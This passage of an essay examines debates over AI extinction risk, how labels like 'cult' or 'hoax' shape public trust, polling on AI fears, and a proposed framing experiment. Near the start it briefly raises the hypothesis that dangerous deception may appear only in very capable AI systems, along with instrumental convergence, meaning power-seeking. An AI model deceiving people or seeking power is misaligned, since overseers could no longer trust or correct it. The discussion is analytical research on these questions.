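The same test is useful for judging replies to critics, with the critic's best objection in place of the premises. Alexander does well on the first part when he quotes Pinker's argument about intelligence before replying to it. He is less thorough about corporate motives. When he called stories about them clearly false, he was answering people who think the warnings are a trick. Karpf's more careful claim, that a sincere executive can still favour rules that suit his company, needs a different answer.

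Yudkowsky and Soares answer less well the objection that AI might improve gradually. They state it, but in their dragon example they assume that slow growth gives the owners no useful chance to learn, which is the point in dispute. The commenter who suggested that dangerous deception might appear only in very capable systems made a better case in a few lines. Researchers could also test that suggestion, at least in part, by checking whether deception becomes more common or harder to detect as models improve.

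Members of the effective altruism forum responded both well and badly to Barnett and colleagues' critical essay, which one of them had posted in full because he liked it. One of the first replies said that Yudkowsky had, "unsurprisingly", anticipated this sort of objection in the Sequences, and linked to a page on "logical rudeness". That reply referred readers to an authority instead of answering the objection. Other commenters argued about evidence and logic. One who had heard Yudkowsky and Soares on podcasts also wanted them to give more empirical evidence, and offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

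Comments on a copy of Landau-Taylor's essay on LessWrong were similarly mixed. One reader, who expects AI to take longer than many do, said that none of their reasoning looked like the forecasting Landau-Taylor described. Another disliked his talk of a single doomer movement. These were fair complaints about how he stated his opponents' views, but they don't answer the most uncomfortable part of his essay, the evidence that people who feared AI helped to fund the companies building it.

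Defenders often suspect that critics have not heard the argument. Severin Field tested this in 2025 by asking 111 AI experts how familiar they were with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the third premise, although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried experts also tended to know the fewest concepts.

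Safety writers can take some comfort from this, but the survey does not show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who are already worried may read more about the subject. An expert might know that power is useful for many goals without knowing the technical name for the idea. Familiarity also doesn't guarantee agreement. Thorstad knows the literature on instrumental convergence in detail and still rejects the prediction of catastrophe.

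The survey is also awkward for the safety writers, who have had years to explain the idea. A commenter on the 2022 debate, who thought Pinker had missed the point, asked what good, widely shared introductions to the idea existed. The commenter could name only one, the video maker Robert Miles, and admitted that "you could easily miss him".

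## What framing does to belief and trust

Most people form an opinion from a headline that calls somebody a cultist or a whistleblower, and will never read Carlsmith's premises or compare Pinker's letters with Alexander's. Psychologists and political scientists have measured some effects of such wording, but they have studied the word "cult" and AI in separate studies.

### The word "cult"

In *The Psychological Framing of Cults* (1992), Jeffrey Pfeifer had people read about a young man who joins a group and goes through its indoctrination. Everyone read the same account, except that the group was either the Unification Church, the Marines or a Catholic seminary. Readers judged the process more harshly when the group was the Unification Church. Pfeifer's explanation was that people anchor their judgement on the group's name and pay less attention to what the group does.

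Some of this apparent prejudice may have been reasonable. A reader who had heard that the Moonies separated recruits from their families, or who knew that the Marines answer to an elected government, had grounds for reading the same sentence differently depending on the organisation. The experiment can't separate the effect of such knowledge from that of dislike. It also varied the names of real organisations, which have histories, rather than the word "cult" itself.

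Paul Olson tested the effect of the word "cult" in *The public perception of "cults" and "new religious movements"* (2006). In 2004 he asked 2,400 randomly selected Nebraskans how comfortable they would feel if a neighbour joined various kinds of group. According to Thomson (2024), more than 80 percent said they would be uncomfortable living next door to a member of a cult, against 6.1 percent for a new Christian church. That gap exaggerates the word's effect, because "Christian" also signals to most Nebraskans that the group shares their religion. The fairer comparison is with "new religious movement", the neutral term scholars use, which drew a milder response than "cult" did.

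Even so, the word "cult" conveys some information, and few people would want to live next door to a group that fits its everyday meaning. Olson's respondents knew nothing about the group except its label, but newspaper readers usually get some facts along with the label, as Pfeifer's participants did.

Neither study tested whether people would believe the group's claims about the world. Someone can refuse to live beside a cultist and still believe the cultist's warning that the river is rising. Pfeifer's result makes it plausible that a label would also change how people judge an argument, but this is a guess, because the study was about recruitment.

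### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

The best framing experiments on AI test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

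Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter. The table shows how the group that read about catastrophe differed from the control group. The final column accounts for the number of tests, because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

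| Rating | Difference from control group | Holds up after correction? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 in the first study, +0.25 in the third | Yes, both times |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 in the first study, +0.12 in the third | Only in the first |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 in the second study, +0.11 in the third | No, though the second study came very close |
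| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 in the second study, +0.07 in the third | No |

The headlines raised belief in catastrophe slightly, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7 percent of the scale's range. The only result that favours the critics, a drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of present harms, disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more people. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

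This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes a person care less about bias or job losses. It doesn't settle Merve Hickok's complaint about policymakers, who, unlike survey participants, have to ration their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, likewise accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

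### What one sitting can change

Longer reading has a clearer effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles, one of which warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test.

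After the reading, participants took a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the data were about 147,000 times more likely if the reading changed their views than if it changed nothing. This is overwhelming evidence of a change, but it doesn't show how large the change was. Participants also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37. This result is less reliable than the Bayes factor suggests, because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions tended to produce more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall even if the reading had no effect.

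The packet made people gloomier about AI, but it did not clearly persuade them that humans could lose control of it. That claim is the closest to the core argument and the one that most worries the AI safety community. The result on it was inconclusive, and a larger sample might have found an effect.

The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI systems, some of which described the systems in human terms. The human terms made almost no difference to participants' opinions. Loaded wording doesn't always work, so we can't assume that "cult" or "doomer" is powerful just because it sounds powerful.

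A live event also changed some people's estimates of the danger. When Nate Soares spoke about his book at Harvard in March 2026, 89 audience members gave an estimate before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the moderator, reports that the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, though 61 percent of respondents didn't change their estimate. Newcomers shifted most, with nine of the 15 who had known a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

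The gradient makes sense, since people who have already heard an argument learn nothing new from hearing it again. But only about half of the audience answered both surveys, everyone there had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and there was no comparison group. Respondents may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard.

### From belief to action

Persuading someone that AI is dangerous and getting them to do something about it may need different messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. They asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

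Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, although they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The study came largely from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public. Its staff therefore had a practical reason to find out which messages work, and no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to do badly.

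Forced choices are good for ranking messages, but one of the 18 had to come last even if all of them would have moved people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth and ignore dangers unlike any they have lived through. They measured which messages people preferred, but didn't test any of these explanations.

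In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial measuring how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the trial to people in AI safety and questions how much of their public messaging has centred on catastrophe.

All of this evidence rests on what people say they would do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try to persuade 14,779 people, and measured real signatures and donations as well as opinions. They found no correlation between how much a conversation changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. Talking to a chatbot differs from reading a headline, but the result is a reason not to treat a shift on a five-point scale as a forecast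 of votes or donations.

### Who gives the warning

There is less evidence on messengers. The most relevant comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes two rounds of focus groups where American conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

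In August, the researchers replaced the three executives with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and both sides now found catastrophe plausible. Engagious credits the real example and may be right, but the researchers also rewrote other parts of the script. For example, they admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and they replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it dehumanises them. With only a handful of groups and no control condition, they can't tell which change mattered.

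In the first round, people also supported the proposed rules, such as government testing and a way to switch systems off in a crisis, whether or not they feared catastrophe. Someone who accepts the hoax frame could still want AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

The outlet may matter as well as the speaker. *AI X-risk in the News*, another forum post, reports tests in which people rated their concern before and after one news item. Concern rose by 1.5 points for items from *The Economist* and CNN, by 1.3 for CNBC and *Time*, and by 0.7 to 0.9 for Fox News. The post suggests that reputable sources persuade better, but each outlet ran a different item, so the strength of the item could equally explain the difference. Testing the same article under different logos would help separate the two explanations.

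### What the news contains

Experimenters choose what their participants read, so to learn what ordinary readers see, researchers use content analysis. They sort a large sample of coverage by subject, tone and source. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen did this for 760 articles from six British news outlets in *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a Reuters Institute study. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and roughly one in eight mentioned Elon Musk. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government.

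*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, covers 30 years of the *New York Times*. The newspaper's coverage of AI was consistently more hopeful than pessimistic, but worry about losing control of AI became more common in the later years. British headlines may have become darker after ChatGPT appeared. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of those headlines by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage often involves existential themes. Headlines are usually the most alarming part of an article, so a study limited to them probably overstates how alarming the coverage was.

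All three studies predate the events of 2026, and the balance of coverage that September may have been very different. The finding about sources is most worth updating. If reporters still rely on industry for quotations, readers hear about the danger largely from company leaders, who failed to convince conservatives in the focus groups. That would help the sales-pitch frame spread even if nobody promoted it.

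### What the polls say

Public First conducted the best-known poll of September 2026 for Politico. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) put the poll's main figure in the headline. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), published in Chinese by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gave the full breakdown: 17 percent thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46 percent saw a large or moderate risk, 15 percent saw a small one, and 7 percent saw none. The rest didn't know.

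News outlets framed the same poll numbers differently. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) stays close to the poll question. The Common Dreams headline turns seeing a risk into fearing one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) goes furthest. A person can see a moderate risk of something without being terrified of it, as most drivers do.

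Differences in the question matter even more than differences in the headline. Two surveys by the think tank Rethink Priorities show this. *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name three likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without giving them a list. An earlier survey showed Americans the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and asked if they agreed, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* followed it up. Other pollsters have asked about concern, in a survey included in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, or about likelihood, as reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about a potential threat to human survival.

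| Source | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | British adults, 2024 | Named AI, unprompted, among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 9% |
| Jain | 3,008 US voters, May–June 2026 | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| MarketingProfs | 1,110 US adults, late 2024 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| Rethink Priorities | US adults, 2023 | Agreed with the extinction statement | 59% |
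| Sputnik | US adults, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | US adults, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

These figures come from different years and two countries, so wording doesn't explain all of the range. But "concerned" is especially ambiguous, because it can mean that someone thinks the outcome is probable or only that it would be terrible. Climate change, which 58 percent of the British respondents named, comes to mind much more easily than AI, yet many people will agree that AI is a danger once somebody mentions it.

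Support for remedies also varies with the options a poll offers, so a campaigner for a pause and a campaigner for mild regulation could each cite a real figure. When the Politico poll asked whether to pause more advanced AI or continue, 48 percent chose a pause and 31 percent chose to continue. Quinnipiac University included slowing down among four options, and 47 percent chose it, while 30 percent wanted to stop until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

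Few people vote on the issue. In Jain's poll, 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves only about 2 percent who thought it likely and did. "Don't care" is a harsh description, since people may care about a risk they see no way to affect. The worry people do volunteer is about work. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64 percent. In June 2026, 71 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64 percent two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*.

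Worry about AI ending humanity is starting to divide along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44 percent, leaving a gap of 17 points.

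### Whom people trust

Most Americans already have little trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent said they had little or no trust in them, and only 3 percent had a lot. In Anthropic's own survey, 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology and 43 percent trusted independent experts, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*.

The gap between 15 and 43 percent suggests how labels might affect trust. When the public sees a safety researcher as an independent expert rather than as part of the industry, nearly three times as many people are inclined to listen. Calling the researcher's warnings a sales pitch moves the researcher into the industry category. Calling the researcher a cultist presumably damages trust even more, though nobody has measured that effect.

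Trust in effective altruists is harder to poll, because many respondents may not know who they are and people will give opinions about groups they have never met. When researchers asked residents of Washington, DC, about a list of religious movements that included a fictitious one, one person in ten claimed to have heard of it. A useful poll about effective altruism would first have to ask respondents what they think it is.

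### Why the polls can't show a backlash

Concern about AI was high after the Trump administration began mocking the warnings in September, but the polls don't show whether the mockery raised or lowered it.

Timing is the simplest problem. Public First questioned people from 13 to 15 September, and Trump published his "hoax" posts on the 14th, so some people answered before they could have seen them. The poll also came just after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, which both gave people new reasons to worry. Its results therefore reflect the combined effect of these events.

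It is also unclear how much opinion changed. Most of the September polls asked questions with no earlier version to compare, and Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare. Quinnipiac did have a baseline, because *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had asked in March whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. By the end of September, 53 percent expected more harm, which the university described as little changed.

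Even a large and certain rise in concern would not show whether the campaign worked, because the rise has to be compared with what would have happened without the campaign. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 percent of people were worried in August, that the resignation and the essay would have raised this to 65 percent, and that the campaign talked 5 percent of people out of worrying. A September poll would then show 60 percent, a rise of 10 points, even though the campaign had worked as its organisers hoped.

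Comparing the parties doesn't support the inference either. After the posts, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI very serious. This gap is weak evidence that Republicans were following their president. YouGov had already published the gap between liberals and conservatives by 15 September, so most of it must have opened earlier. The two surveys also asked different questions of differently defined groups.

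Better data may come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked about 1,300 Americans the same core questions in February and March and again in June and July. A third round would allow a proper comparison of opinion before and after the campaign, though with samples this size, a change of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. It still couldn't separate the campaign's effect from that of everything else that happened in September. It also might not measure trust in the campaign's main targets, effective altruists and Anthropic, which the attacks could have damaged without changing what anyone thinks about AI.

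### The experiment nobody has run

No experiment seems to have tested what happens when people hear AI safety groups called a cult. It would not be difficult to do. A simple version needs four groups of readers, because it varies two things at once:

1. Everyone reads the same factual description of an organisation that warns about AI. For half of them, the description includes a critic who calls the organisation a cult. For the other half, the critic calls it mistaken.
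2. Within each half, some people read only the organisation's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The others read its argument, with reasons for each premise and the main objections.
3. Everyone then rates how far they trust the organisation, how likely they think each premise is, and how strong they found the case.

The second step matters most because it separates testimony from argument. If the label lowered belief in the bare estimate but not ratings of the argument, readers would be using it sensibly. If it lowered both equally, many readers would be committing the genetic fallacy, judging the argument by its source.

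The study would have to be fairly large. If the label shifted people's answers by a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, researchers would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If the label's effect on the estimate were larger than its effect on the argument by the same amount, they would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 3,100 in total, to have the same chance of detecting the difference. Hoes and Gilardi recruited that many or nearly that many for each of their studies.

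Using an invented organisation would avoid accusing real people and keep participants' existing opinions of Yudkowsky or Anthropic from affecting the results. Some versions should add true facts about a real case, such as the secrecy at Leverage Research, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of evidence that might justify it. The researchers should also question participants again a few weeks later, since a label heard once may have a less lasting effect than one heard every day.

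Finally, the experiment should offer participants a link to the full argument and record who opens it. After seeing a headline that calls the argument's source a cult, a reader at home might never click on the argument, even if they would rate it fairly when an experimenter showed it to them.
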